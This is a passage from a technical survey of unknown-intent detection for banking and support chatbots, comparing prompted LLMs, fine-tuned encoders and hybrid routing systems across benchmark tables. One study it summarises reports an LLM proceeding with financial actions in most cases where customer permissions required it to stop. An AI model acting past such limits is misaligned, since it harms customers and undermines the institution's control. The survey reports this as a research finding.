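| Names only, five nearest | 0.772 | 58.9% | 17% | 0.838 | 74.5% | 15% |
| 10 examples | 0.906 | 54.9% | 4% | 0.948 | 87.1% | 5% |
| 10 examples, five nearest | 0.905 | 58.6% | 5% | 0.922 | 91.1% | 9% |
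| 45 examples | 0.907 | 53.9% | 3% | 0.957 | 85.6% | 4% |
| 45 examples, five nearest | 0.908 | 56.4% | 4% | 0.948 | 90.5% | 5% |

On BANKING77, adding ten examples per intent made GPT-4o accept more messages, both valid and out-of-distribution. ID F1 rose by 13 points and the share of valid messages it refused fell from 18% to 4%, but OOD recall fell by 11 points. Because the model accepted more of both kinds, the drop in OOD recall alone does not show that examples made it worse at recognising unknown requests.

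The normal model from the theory sections can separate the two effects if we treat GPT-4o as applying a hidden threshold to a hidden score. The scores of known and unknown requests lie about 1.3 standard deviations apart without examples and about 1.8 apart with ten examples. The examples therefore improved the separation but made the threshold more lenient. If a developer could move the threshold back to the point where GPT-4o refuses 18% of valid messages, the prompt with examples would catch about 82% of unknown requests, compared with 66% without examples. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the main drawback of the few-shot prompt is the lack of an adjustable threshold.

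On CLINC150, ten examples improved both OOD recall and ID F1. They also improved both slightly on DSTC Finance, a set of finance conversations with 38 intents, where OOD recall was already 92.3% with names alone. The effect differed for other models. On CLINC150, ten examples raised OOD recall from 55% to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why examples can make a model more willing to accept

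One likely reason is that examples show how broad an intent is. The name "card linking" doesn't suggest lost cards, but one of the intent's messages in BANKING77 comes from a customer who has found a lost card. A model that has seen this message has more reason to accept similar ones, and also to accept a report of a stolen card. Where intents are clearly distinct, as in most of CLINC150, examples add detail without bringing an intent much closer to its neighbours. This would explain why examples lowered recall on only one of the three public datasets, BANKING77.

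The balance of the examples may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' largest prompt, all 200 examples belong to known intents, which could make the model treat "unknown" as a rare answer. They instead suggest that what the model learns from known intents doesn't transfer to unknown ones and may act as noise.

Sali and Toraman's few-shot prompt also has different instructions from their zero-shot prompt. It adds that "fallback" should be used "only when no other tool is applicable", which favours acceptance, whereas the worked examples that end in "fallback" favour rejection. Comparing zero with ten examples therefore does not separate the effect of the examples from that of the wording. Going from 10 to 45 examples with the same instructions lowered recall by only 1.0 point on BANKING77 and 1.5 points on CLINC150.

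Prompt length is probably not the main cause. Showing GPT-4o only the five nearest intents makes the prompt far shorter, but with ten examples per intent, this raised OOD recall on BANKING77 by less than 4 points. Recall was still well below the level reached with intent names alone.

### Fewer candidate intents

Retrieving only the five nearest intents raised OOD recall on both datasets when the prompt included examples, but lowered it by 7 to 8 points when the prompt gave only intent names. Sali and Toraman offer no firm explanation. A short list of closely related names may make one of them look like a reasonable match when there are no examples to show otherwise. Retrieval can also leave out the correct intent, so that the model has to reject or misroute a valid message.

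Sali and Toraman kept a quarter of the intents as unknown and varied the number of known ones. On CLINC150, going from 37 to 112 known intents lowered GPT-4o's OOD recall from 87% to 79% with intent names only and from 91% to 78% with ten examples. They conclude that newer models handle many intents much better than GPT-3.5 did. This may be right, but the GPT-3.5 results come from BANKING77, which this experiment doesn't include. CLINC150's intents cover ten domains, so many of the added ones have little in common with any given unknown request.

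*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (October 2026) tested a much smaller LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, on CLINC150 with lists of two, five or ten intents chosen by keyword search, plus a "none" option. As the lists grew from two to ten intents, the model's refusal rate fell from 85% to 63% on the dataset's own out-of-scope messages and from 6.3% to 2.4% on valid messages, so part of the change was again a general shift towards accepting.

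The same benchmark also tests near-OOD detection directly, using a list of five similar intents that omits the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B chose "none" for only 45% of these messages. With five retrieved intents, it chose "none" for 67% of the out-of-scope messages, most of which have little to do with any listed intent.

### How the prompt asks for a refusal

*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt. An *implicit* prompt asks which class a message belongs to and tells the model to answer "unknown" if unsure. An *explicit* prompt asks only whether the message is an outlier that differs in intent from the examples, so classifying the message takes a second prompt.

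The tests covered four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, with a fifth of the intents unknown. Each known intent had five labelled messages, and each prompt showed the five messages most similar to the new one. The explicit prompt, which asked directly about outliers, had higher OOD recall and F1, while the implicit prompt, which offered "unknown" as one more possible answer, had higher precision. Both differences were highly consistent across the 60 runs of each prompt. Asking directly about outliers probably makes the model look for differences.

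Grote and colleagues also tried adding five messages from other unknown intents as examples of outliers. Their text is inconsistent about the result, but their reported effect sizes indicate that these examples raised the explicit prompt's precision and lowered its recall to about the level of the implicit prompt. The examples were random, so most were probably unlike the message being classified. This may lead a model to treat only very different messages as outliers.

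Small changes in wording can have large effects too. Wang and colleagues tried variations of their prompt on Llama 2 70B. The original gave an OOD recall of 49%. Changing the role described at the start lowered it to 41%, and presenting the task as naming new intents lowered it to 28%. Asking the model to give its reasons before its answer lowered recall to 42% and hardly changed ID accuracy.

Class names also carry information. In the October 2026 benchmark, replacing them with neutral codes while keeping the descriptions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's detection of missing classes by 20 points on news topics and 31 on encyclopedia entries. Each comparison used at most 20 texts, so the sizes of these drops are very uncertain. Rewording the "none" option to fit the task made no difference to Qwen's results.

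### Five examples per intent: LLM against encoder

The comparisons with UniNL are between a prompted LLM and an encoder trained on far more data. Chen and Wang (2025) make a fairer comparison in *On Collaborating Small and Large Models for Few-shot Intent Detection*. They ran Qwen2.5-72B with five examples per intent on the near-OOD tests that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues used in 2022, and built a system that combines the LLM with a small RoBERTa model. The RoBERTa rows below are the 2022 results, and the last column is again calculated from recall and precision.

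| Test | System | OOD recall | OOD precision | OOD F1 | Valid refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77-OOS | RoBERTa | 83.1% | 46.3% | 0.595 | 52% |
| BANKING77-OOS | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% | 85.1% | 0.597 | 4% |
| BANKING77-OOS | Combined | 59.4% | 86.9% | 0.706 | 5% |
| CLINC150 banking | RoBERTa | 78.4% | 78.6% | 0.785 | 15% |
| CLINC150 banking | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.6% | 97.3% | 0.761 | 1% |
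| CLINC150 banking | Combined | 86.0% | 92.9% | 0.893 | 5% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | RoBERTa | 86.8% | 63.3% | 0.728 | 35% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | Qwen2.5-72B | 42.6% | 99.3% | 0.597 | under 1% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | Combined | 84.0% | 96.4% | 0.894 | 2% |

Qwen alone ties with RoBERTa in OOD F1 on BANKING77-OOS and scores lower on the other two tests. But the two systems make opposite errors. RoBERTa's threshold on BANKING77-OOS is so strict that it refuses half of all valid messages, while Qwen accepts nearly every message that looks plausible. Under the normal model, a RoBERTa detector adjusted to refuse only 4% of valid messages, as Qwen does, would catch about 21% of OOD messages, compared with Qwen's 46%. If 5% of messages were OOD, about 36% of Qwen's refusals would be correct, compared with 8% of RoBERTa's at its original threshold.

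This is the best evidence here that a prompted LLM separates near-OOD requests better than a fine-tuned encoder when both have five examples. However, the LLM still misses more than half of these requests on the hardest test. The encoder is also an ordinary RoBERTa, fine-tuned without the improved methods described earlier, such as matching pairs of messages or learning from unlabelled ones.

The combined system works in several steps:

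1. Qwen writes additional examples for each intent, and RoBERTa trains on them together with the five real ones.
2. Many slightly different classification layers on top of RoBERTa vote on each new message. If more than half agree on the leading intent and the runner-up gets less than 2.5% of the votes, the system accepts the leading intent.
3. Otherwise, Qwen gets a shortlist of the most likely intents, with descriptions that stress how they differ, plus a "none" option.
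4. If Qwen picks an intent, the system reorders the shortlist and asks again. It refuses the message if either answer is "none".

If Qwen and RoBERTa still prefer different intents after this, Qwen makes a final comparison between the two.

Asking twice raises recall because the order of the options can affect the answer. Without the second question, OOD F1 on BANKING77-OOS falls from 0.706 to 0.667. A shorter shortlist helps much more in the small domains. Reducing it from all ten intents to two raised OOD recall from 73% to 86% on banking and from 61% to 84% on credit cards. On BANKING77-OOS, reducing it from 50 to 10 raised recall only from 58% to 59%. The ten most likely intents probably include all the ones Qwen would confuse with the unknown request, so removing the other 40 doesn't help much.

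Grote and colleagues give another reason to expect that combinations help. They compared the majority vote of their four LLMs with that of three small few-shot classifiers:

| | Both right | Only LLMs right | Only classifiers right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with known intents | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Messages with unknown intents | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

The LLMs caught 42% of messages with unknown intents, and the classifiers caught 38%. Both caught the same message about 19% of the time, slightly more than the 16% expected if their successes were independent. A system that refuses whenever either group does would catch about 61%. It would refuse at most 15% of valid messages, because that is the share on which at least one group made an error of any kind. Grote and colleagues didn't build such a system, and running four LLMs and three classifiers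 on every message would be expensive.

### Claude against a fully trained RoBERTa

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, August 2026) seems to show a much larger advantage for LLMs. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM from 2025, with RoBERTa on CLINC150. Claude received only the list of intents and could answer "oos" (out of scope). RoBERTa was trained as a K+1 classifier on 15,250 messages, including 250 out-of-scope ones.

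| System | ID accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 89.2% | 85.6% | 0.850 |
| RoBERTa, full training data | 96.0% | 58.1% | 0.730 |

Rodrigues and Vas attribute Claude's higher recall to its knowledge of the world. However, the two systems again refuse very different numbers of messages. The F1 scores imply that RoBERTa wrongly refused about 11 of the 4,500 valid messages, and Claude about 160. Under the normal model, both results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98, the same value Ren and colleagues measured for fine-tuned BERT on this dataset. RoBERTa could probably match Claude's recall if a developer set it to refuse as many valid messages.

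This is still impressive for a model with no training examples, but it isn't evidence about near-OOD messages, because the test used CLINC150's own OOD messages, which are mostly far-OOD.

Claude's clearest advantage in the study was in handling new intents. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary applications. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the first scored 0% on the second because it had no outputs for the new intents, while Claude scored about 94% on both when given the list of intents for each. This would help a bank that often adds intents. However, Claude took about a second per message, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

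### Models from 2026

The LLMs in the BANKING77 tests above came out between 2023 and early 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. Even SCOPE (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) used Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and other models of that period for its banking split. None of these tests covers a 2026 model on unknown banking requests with one to ten examples per intent.

In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) tested 2026 models on a related task, sorting customer-support tickets into queues. Each model received a text, a list of eight or nine queues and a "None of these" option, but no examples. In half of the 300 cases, one of the listed queues was right. The other half were tickets whose own queue was missing from the list in the near-OOD version, and film reviews and newsgroup posts in the far-OOD version. A decision counted as correct if the model picked the right queue or, where there was none,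 refused.

| Model | Correct decisions, own queue missing | Correct decisions, unrelated texts | Wrong queue chosen with at least 90% confidence, own queue missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.0% | 66.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 67.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7% | 69.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.0% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

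The first two columns count both correct queue choices and correct refusals, but a rough calculation can separate them. If Claude Opus 5.5 refused every unrelated text, that made half of its decisions correct, and its score of 69.7% means that it also chose the right queue for about 39% of the tickets that had one. If it did equally well on such tickets in the near-OOD test, those correct choices alone would make up about 20% of all decisions, slightly more than its total score of 18.7%. It must then have refused almost none of the tickets whose queue was missing. The same calculation gives a near-OOD recall of at most 16% for any of the six models.

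These figures probably exaggerate how badly 2026 models would do on banking intents. If a model picks the right queue for only about a third of the tickets, the queues overlap or depend on facts outside the ticket. When a ticket's own queue is missing, a neighbouring queue may fit reasonably well and be a defensible choice. On another of Marín's tests, made up of everyday requests and tickets, the same six models decided correctly in 89% to 94% of cases, and half of those cases also had no right option.

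Marín's models had to state their confidence, which could be used to set the missing threshold (last column). The GPT models assigned more than half of the tickets whose queue was missing to a wrong queue with at least 90% confidence, so a 90% cut-off would not catch these errors. The Claude models rarely did this, so a cut-off on their stated confidence could catch many of their errors, provided that they are more confident when they are right.

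*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, also found differences between models. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected 37% to 64% of documents from outside these categories, depending on the prompt, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected 3% to 20%. The audit did not measure how many valid documents the models rejected, so a high rate may just reflect a general tendency to reject documents.

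There is little direct evidence on whether longer reasoning helps. Marín used default settings, and the six models typically answered within 0.8 to 2.3 seconds, which leaves little time for reasoning. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives an example of how reasoning can go wrong on banking messages. For "How do I locate my card?", a faster model chose "card_arrival", the BANKING77 label, while a model that reasoned in more depth inferred that the card was missing and chose "lost_or_stolen_card". BANKING77-OOS holds out the lost-card intent, so a model that reasoned this way might refuse the message. The test would count the refusal as an error if "card_arrival" is a known intent, although many people would also infer that the card was missing.

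## Data from deployed assistants, and systems that combine two models

CLINC150 and BANKING77 have plenty of examples for nearly every intent, and researchers create the unknown requests by removing some of the intents. When a company launches an assistant, its staff usually write only a handful of examples per intent, and the unknown requests come from customers, who can ask about anything.

### Messages from live chatbots

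*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) introduced three datasets from chatbots built on Haptik's platform. Domain experts wrote the training messages after studying earlier customer queries. The test messages are the first ones that real customers sent over 15 days. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) added three internal datasets from Amazon. Two of them, ALC and ADP, come from a shopping assistant. The third, OADP, comes from a question forum and has no training messages, so systems train on ADP and are tested on questions from a different source.

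| Dataset | Subject | Known intents | Training messages per intent | Test messages | OOD share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | mattresses | 21 | 16 | 397 | 42% |
| Curekart | fitness supplements | 28 | 21 | 991 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 | online gaming | 59 | 8 | 983 | 72% |
| ALC | one category of technical products | 8 | 19 | 466 | 27% |
| ADP | six such categories | 13 | 53 | 894 | 10% |
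| OADP | more than ten such categories | 13 | none of its own | 486 | 12% |

The training figures are averages, and the classes are uneven, so some intents have far fewer examples than average. Intents also differ in breadth. The mattress shop has a general intent for offers and a specific one for its 100-night trial. At the gaming site, "chat with an agent" covers incorrect transactions, missing bonuses and unpaid winnings.

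Many of the unknown messages are close to what the chatbot supports. One customer of the mattress shop wrote "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" All four commercial or open-source platforms in the 2020 study classified this as a request to check whether the shop delivers to a given postcode. A customer of the supplement seller asked whether a diabetic patient could take a product, a near-OOD question with possible medical consequences.

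The OOD label in HINT3 also covers messages that mix languages or use a non-Latin script. Some of these may be supported requests in an unfamiliar form, which is covariate shift. The datasets don't separate these from unsupported requests, and they don't separate near-OOD from far-OOD.

The OOD shares are much higher than the 5% in the earlier worked examples. The HINT3 chatbots were small and served customers during a pandemic, so their OOD shares of 42% to 72% may not be typical. Arora, Jain and Merugu prepared the Amazon test sets for their experiments, so those shares may not match the assistant's traffic either. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that unsupported requests are rare.

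Human annotators also found these messages hard to label. In HINT3, they agreed on only 73% to 80% of them, mainly because broad intents overlapped with narrower ones, and domain experts resolved the disagreements. On such data, a difference of two or three points between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

### SetFit and artificial negatives

The small model in the 2024 study is SetFit, which Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*. It starts from a sentence encoder, a model that already gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and trains in two steps:

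1. Form pairs of labelled messages. Training moves the embeddings of two messages with the same class closer together and those of messages with different classes further apart.
2. Compute embeddings for the original messages with the adjusted encoder, and train a simple classifier on them.

Like DNNC, SetFit trains on pairs of messages to get more training data from a few examples. With eight examples per class, SetFit scored 62.3 on average across five datasets, while ordinary fine-tuning of a larger RoBERTa model scored 43.0. With 64 examples, the lead fell to less than six points. These tests measured only classification among known classes. Unlike DNNC, SetFit embeds each message separately, so it doesn't have to compare a new message with every stored example.

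Arora, Jain and Merugu added artificial OOD messages to SetFit's training data. A program found the keywords in a known message and either deleted each one or replaced it with five random letters. "Looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a" or "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". The artificial messages made up a fifth of the training set.

This *negative augmentation* addresses the weakness that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found in RoBERTa, which stayed confident about banking messages even after their most informative words were masked. It teaches the classifier that a familiar sentence pattern is not enough for a confident prediction. It doesn't teach the classifier to distinguish one meaningful keyword from another, which it must do to handle a report of a stolen card.

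### SetFit against prompted LLMs

The 2024 study compared SetFit with seven LLMs from 2023 and 2024. For each new message, the prompt contained the most similar training examples of each intent, along with a generated description of the intent. It replaced the intent names in the public datasets with codes and asked the model to reason before answering. These are the results for SetFit and two of the best LLMs:

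| | SetFit | SetFit with augmentation | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD recall, SOFMattress | 56.3% | 68.1% | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| OOD recall, Curekart | 29.3% | 59.2% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| OOD recall, Powerplay11 | 79.8% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 60.2% |
| OOD recall, ALC | 59.4% | 84.4% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| OOD recall, ADP | 2.2% | 15.4% | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| OOD recall, OADP | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 26.8% |
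| Average F1, all six datasets | 0.600 | 0.658 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| Median response time | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 1.7 s | 3.6 s |

Augmentation closed a little under half of the gap in average F1 between SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku. Claude still scored higher, but was about 56 times slower.

The recall figures depend partly on how the researchers tuned each system. They chose the settings with the best overall F1, and because only one ADP message in ten is OOD, a system loses little F1 there by hardly ever refusing. SetFit caught 2 of the 91 OOD messages on ADP. Tuning doesn't fully explain this, because Claude was tuned for the same goal and caught 54. On OADP, where the questions come from a different source, Claude caught only 2 of 56. The researchers also chose the settings using the same messages they report results for, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

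Powerplay11 is the exception. Plain SetFit has higher OOD recall there than both LLMs but lower F1 (0.612, compared with 0.646 for Claude), probably because it rejects too many valid messages. The dataset has 59 intents with an average of eight examples each, and RoBERTa also rejected many valid messages under similar conditions on BANKING77-OOS.

### How many intents, and how broad

Arora, Jain and Merugu then ran a controlled experiment to see which properties of the intent list cause LLMs to miss unknown requests. They wrote ten messages for each of 20 narrow shopping intents. Half of the intents ask for a recommendation, such as a laptop under a certain price, and half ask about a particular product, such as whether it has enough memory. They made broader intents by merging up to five from the same half. This let them vary the breadth and the number of intents separately, using ten random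 datasets for each combination.

The LLMs' AUROC fell as intents became broader and as the number of intents grew, and it fell much more than SetFit's. Their accuracy on known intents fell only as the number of intents grew. A developer can't simply avoid both problems, because covering the same requests with narrower intents requires more intents.

The comparison with SetFit is not quite even, though. SetFit supplies a score for each message, while the LLMs supply only a decision to accept or refuse. If a system accepts a share $a$ of ID messages and refuses a share $r$ of OOD messages, the AUROC of its decisions is

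$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{a + r}{2}$$

For $a = 0.95$ and $r = 0.60$, this is 0.78. Under the normal model used earlier, a detector with the same error rates and an adjustable threshold would have an AUROC of 0.91. Part of the fall may therefore come from LLMs accepting inputs more readily, as they did with added examples on BANKING77. The experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of discrimination.

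### Checking a message against the predicted intent

One way to reduce the effect of a long intent list is to compare the message with only one intent. Arora, Jain and Merugu tested this with Mistral 7B, an open model whose embeddings are accessible:

1. The prompt lists the known intents without an option to refuse, and the LLM picks one.
2. The system takes the LLM's embedding of the message and computes its average cosine similarity to the training examples of that intent. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system refuses.

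The second step uses frozen embeddings, unlike the fine-tuned LLaMA detectors described earlier. It takes about 0.3 seconds because the model processes the message without generating an answer.

| Dataset | ID accuracy, prompt alone | ID accuracy, two steps | OOD recall, prompt alone | OOD recall, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 84.2% | 76.7% | 46.5% | 71.5% |
| Curekart | 86.3% | 73.6% | 37.6% | 78.2% |
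| Powerplay11 | 68.9% | 41.1% | 20.5% | 95.0% |

OOD recall rose by 25 to 75 points, and ID accuracy fell by 8 to 28 points. The sum of the two rose on all three datasets, so the improvement is more than a general shift towards refusing. But on Powerplay11, the assistant would now handle only four in ten valid requests correctly.

Overall F1 rose on every dataset, partly because these test sets contain so many OOD messages. If all errors count equally, the second step improves overall accuracy only when more than about 23% to 27% of messages are OOD, depending on the dataset. The HINT3 chatbots receive more than that. For an assistant with 10% OOD traffic, the second step would lower overall accuracy unless the developer chose a more lenient threshold, though it could still be worth using if missing an OOD message is much worse than wrongly refusing a valid request.

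### Sending only uncertain messages to the LLM

Running an LLM on every message is slow, so Arora, Jain and Merugu also built a *hybrid system* that runs SetFit first. SetFit classifies each message several times, each time with a different random tenth of its internal values set to zero, a technique called *Monte Carlo dropout*. If the runs predict different intents, the message goes to the LLM.

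With ten SetFit runs per message and Claude 3 Haiku as the LLM, average F1 was 0.696, compared with 0.658 for SetFit with augmentation and 0.736 for Claude alone. Mean response time was 1.0 second, down from 2.3 seconds for Claude alone. If each SetFit run takes 0.03 seconds, these averages imply that about 30% of messages went to Claude. Most customers would get an answer in about 0.3 seconds, and the rest would wait about 2.6 seconds. Running SetFit in parallel would shorten both times.

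The hybrid did poorly on OADP, where its F1 of 0.489 was only slightly above SetFit's 0.459 and far below Claude's 0.619. The LLM can only correct messages that reach it, and SetFit was evidently consistent in its wrong answers to many of the forum questions, so those questions were not passed on. A near-OOD message that the small model classifies with high confidence would not reach the LLM either.

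More recent figures suggest that delay is a bigger obstacle than price. In tests by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually took about a second per message, but one call in twenty took 1.8 seconds or more. They consider half a second the limit for natural conversation, which matters most for voice assistants. The calls cost 25 US cents per thousand, though adding examples of every intent to the prompt would raise the price.

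### UDRIL: an LLM that chooses among three intents

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, describe a hybrid called UDRIL, built around a classifier that the company Telepathy Labs uses in production. It processes a message as follows:

1. DistilBERT, a small encoder trained only on known intents, ranks the intents.
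2. A method called NNK-Means rebuilds the message's embedding as a combination of reference embeddings learned from known messages. The error of this reconstruction is the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts DistilBERT's first choice.
4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's top three intents and either picks one or rejects the message.

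The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama on five messages per intent. They needed no OOD messages, because any known message becomes an OOD example when its intent is left out of the list of candidates. For instance, one customer asks about reusing a card they had lost and then found. When "card linking" is among the three candidates, the right answer is "card linking". When the candidates are three other intents, perhaps exchange rates, top-up fees and PIN changes, the right answer is to reject the message.

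They tested this on BookData, 6,492 real customer messages that they labelled with 42 intents. With Llama checking every message, fine-tuning had these effects:

| | Llama as released | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| OOD recall | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| OOD precision | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| ID accuracy | 76.8% | 85.6% |

Recall and ID accuracy both rose, so fine-tuning made Llama better at telling known from unknown requests, not just more likely to refuse. About half of its refusals were still wrong.

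Five examples per intent were enough to adapt the LLM, but UDRIL as a whole is not a 5-shot system because DistilBERT was trained on all the available data. Zaera and colleagues also found that an LLM without fine-tuning can make a good classifier worse. As they lowered the uncertainty threshold until Llama checked everything, overall F1 on BookData fell from 0.831 to 0.748 with the released model but stayed at about 0.85 with the fine-tuned one.

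The artificial OOD examples may be too easy for near-OOD detection. UDRIL picks incorrect intents at random as candidates, so most have little to do with the message, whereas a real near-OOD message is paired with the three intents it most resembles. Training on the closest incorrect intents would be more realistic. But where intents overlap, one of these could be an acceptable answer, and training would then teach the LLM to refuse valid messages.

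On two of the three HINT3 datasets, UDRIL classified valid (ID) messages more accurately than the two-step check but had lower OOD recall. On Curekart, its ID accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 73.6% for the two-step check, and its OOD recall was slightly lower at 74.4%. On Powerplay11, its ID accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 41.1%, and its OOD recall was 74.8%, compared with 95.0%. On SOFMattress, UDRIL had higher OOD recall (84.0%, compared with 71.5%) at almost the same ID accuracy.

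These results come from the setting that sent the most messages to Llama, short of sending all of them. Depending on the threshold, between 70% and 96% of Curekart's OOD messages reached the LLM. At the threshold that sent the fewest, the LLM therefore did not check three in ten of them.

### An LLM that confirms or rejects one answer

Sali and Toraman give the LLM an even narrower task. Their DistilRoBERTa classifier picks one intent. GPT-4o sees up to 45 examples of that intent and decides whether the message belongs to it. They tried three prompts:

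- The *balanced* prompt asks for an unbiased decision.
- The *OOD-focused* prompt is more sceptical and tells the model to look out for unknown requests.
- The *contrastive* prompt adds examples of the classifier's second and third choices, as similar messages that do not belong to the predicted intent.

BIT3, used alongside public datasets, is a collection of messages from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications. The banking part has 88 intents with about ten training messages each, and the other two parts have about five messages per intent. Three experts cleaned the messages. BIT3 tests detection with realistic wording and few examples, but its unknown requests are held-out intents, as in the public benchmarks, so it doesn't test requests that nobody had anticipated.

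| System | BIT3 bank: ID F1 | BIT3 bank: OOD recall | BIT3 bank: OOD F1 | BANKING77: ID F1 | BANKING77: OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a threshold | 74.7 | 81.7% | 79.1 | 92.7 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o alone, up to 45 examples per intent | 90.2 | 84.5% | 87.5 | 90.7 | 53.9% |
| Hybrid, balanced | 87.3 | 84.6% | 86.6 | 93.0 | 62.7% |
| Hybrid, OOD-focused | 81.4 | 94.0% | 85.9 | 89.7 | 84.0% |
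| Hybrid, contrastive | 87.7 | 89.6% | 88.5 | 93.3 | 70.7% |

The contrastive hybrid raised OOD F1 on the bank's messages from the classifier's 79.1 to 88.5, but GPT-4o alone reached 87.5. The F1 and recall figures imply that the hybrid refused about 13% of valid messages and GPT-4o alone about 9%. Under the normal model, the two separate known from unknown requests equally well, and the hybrid simply refuses more of both.

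Much the same applies to the result on BANKING77, where the OOD-focused prompt caught 84.0% of unknown requests but also refused about 12% of valid ones, compared with 3% for GPT-4o alone. If a developer could make GPT-4o alone that strict, it would catch about 79% of unknown requests under the normal model. The gain in separation is small, but changing the prompt's wording gives developers something close to an adjustable threshold, which a prompted LLM otherwise lacks. ID F1 was 89.7 with the OOD-focused prompt, down from 93.0 with the balanced prompt.

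Weaker LLMs benefited more clearly. On the insurance messages, Llama 3.1 70B caught 55.6% of unknown requests when choosing among all the intents, with ten examples of each, and 82.3% in the contrastive hybrid. Its ID F1 also rose, from 84.3 to 86.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 63.9% to 85.4%, with ID F1 practically unchanged. Deciding whether a message fits one intent seems much easier for these models than choosing from a long list.

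The narrower task also made OOD recall less sensitive to the number of intents. When Sali and Toraman increased the known insurance intents from 17 to 51, GPT-4o's recall with the few-shot prompt fell from 88% to 64%, while the contrastive hybrid's rose from 90% to 93%. But F1 for the decision to accept or refuse fell by about ten points with both.

This hybrid still calls the LLM for every message, but it saves money because the prompt contains examples of one to three intents instead of all of them. Sali and Toraman suggest calling the LLM only when the classifier is unsure, as UDRIL does, but that would bring back the problem of the classifier's confident mistakes.

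### Reports from 2026

Recent systems in banks and other regulated businesses do more than accept or refuse. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM assistant at the British bank NatWest that asks follow-up questions and then classifies a case as fraud, a scam, a disputed transaction or inconclusive. The questions can resolve ambiguous messages such as "I have a problem with my card". A second LLM detects customers who need another channel, for example because they seem vulnerable, and hands them over. Its precision and recall were both above 90% in the main hand-over scenarios.

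NatWest had no labelled chat logs, so most of the evaluation used about 3,000 simulated customers based on telephone transcripts. With GPT-4.1, classification accuracy was 27.7% better than the old telephone menu's in these simulations, but only 16.0% better when the bank's own experts tested the assistant, perhaps because the simulated customers were easier to deal with. The assistant also blocks requests for products it isn't authorised to discuss, but Atreya and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for those requests. Their figure of over 98% for input filters is for hate speech and attempts to manipulate the model.

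*HIRA* (2026) describes a hybrid system for classifying documents in regulated industries that first retrieves similar documents and then has an LLM check the answer. The system accepts the LLM's label only if it occurs among the retrieved documents and the LLM's stated confidence is high enough. Everything else goes to a person. When people correct a confusion between two categories, the system updates later prompts with terms that distinguish the two. Human review gradually supplies the near-OOD information that a small training set lacks.

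An assistant that identifies the right intent may still take the wrong action. For *Route Before Response* (2026), Cao, Mao and colleagues wrote 600 scenarios based on confidential requests at a financial institution. In some, the requested service exists but the customer lacks permission to use it. An LLM that saw the customer's status but not the institution's rules chose the right type of service in 94.0% of 200 cases, but the right final action in only 41.0%. It went ahead in 96 of the 126 cases where it should have stopped. When ordinary code applied the rules, 97.5% of final actions were right, compared with 95.5% when the LLM had the rules in its prompt.

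That experiment provides little evidence about OOD detection, because the records supplied to the system already showed whether a request was unsupported. It also can't be used to estimate how common such requests are, because Cao, Mao and colleagues chose the mix of scenarios to cover different situations. They note that measuring frequencies would require a sample of real traffic.

The most extensive live test comes from T-Tech. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out support tasks such as credit requests and account checks. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLM proposes each step, and a second model estimates how likely a human operator is to approve it. Important steps that are unlikely to be approved go to an operator. In controlled tests with about 15,000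 customers per group, the system completed 45% of sessions on its own and reduced operators' working time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in how correctly cases were resolved.

The second model was trained on operators' decisions to accept or reject earlier proposals. It was 3.8% more precise than a score based on the LLM's own confidence. Such feedback is plentiful but noisy, because 37% of the 9,370 rejections came from operators' personal preferences or from optional steps. A rejection therefore didn't always mean the proposal was wrong. The method is also far from few-shot, since the LLM was trained on about 170,000 logged steps.

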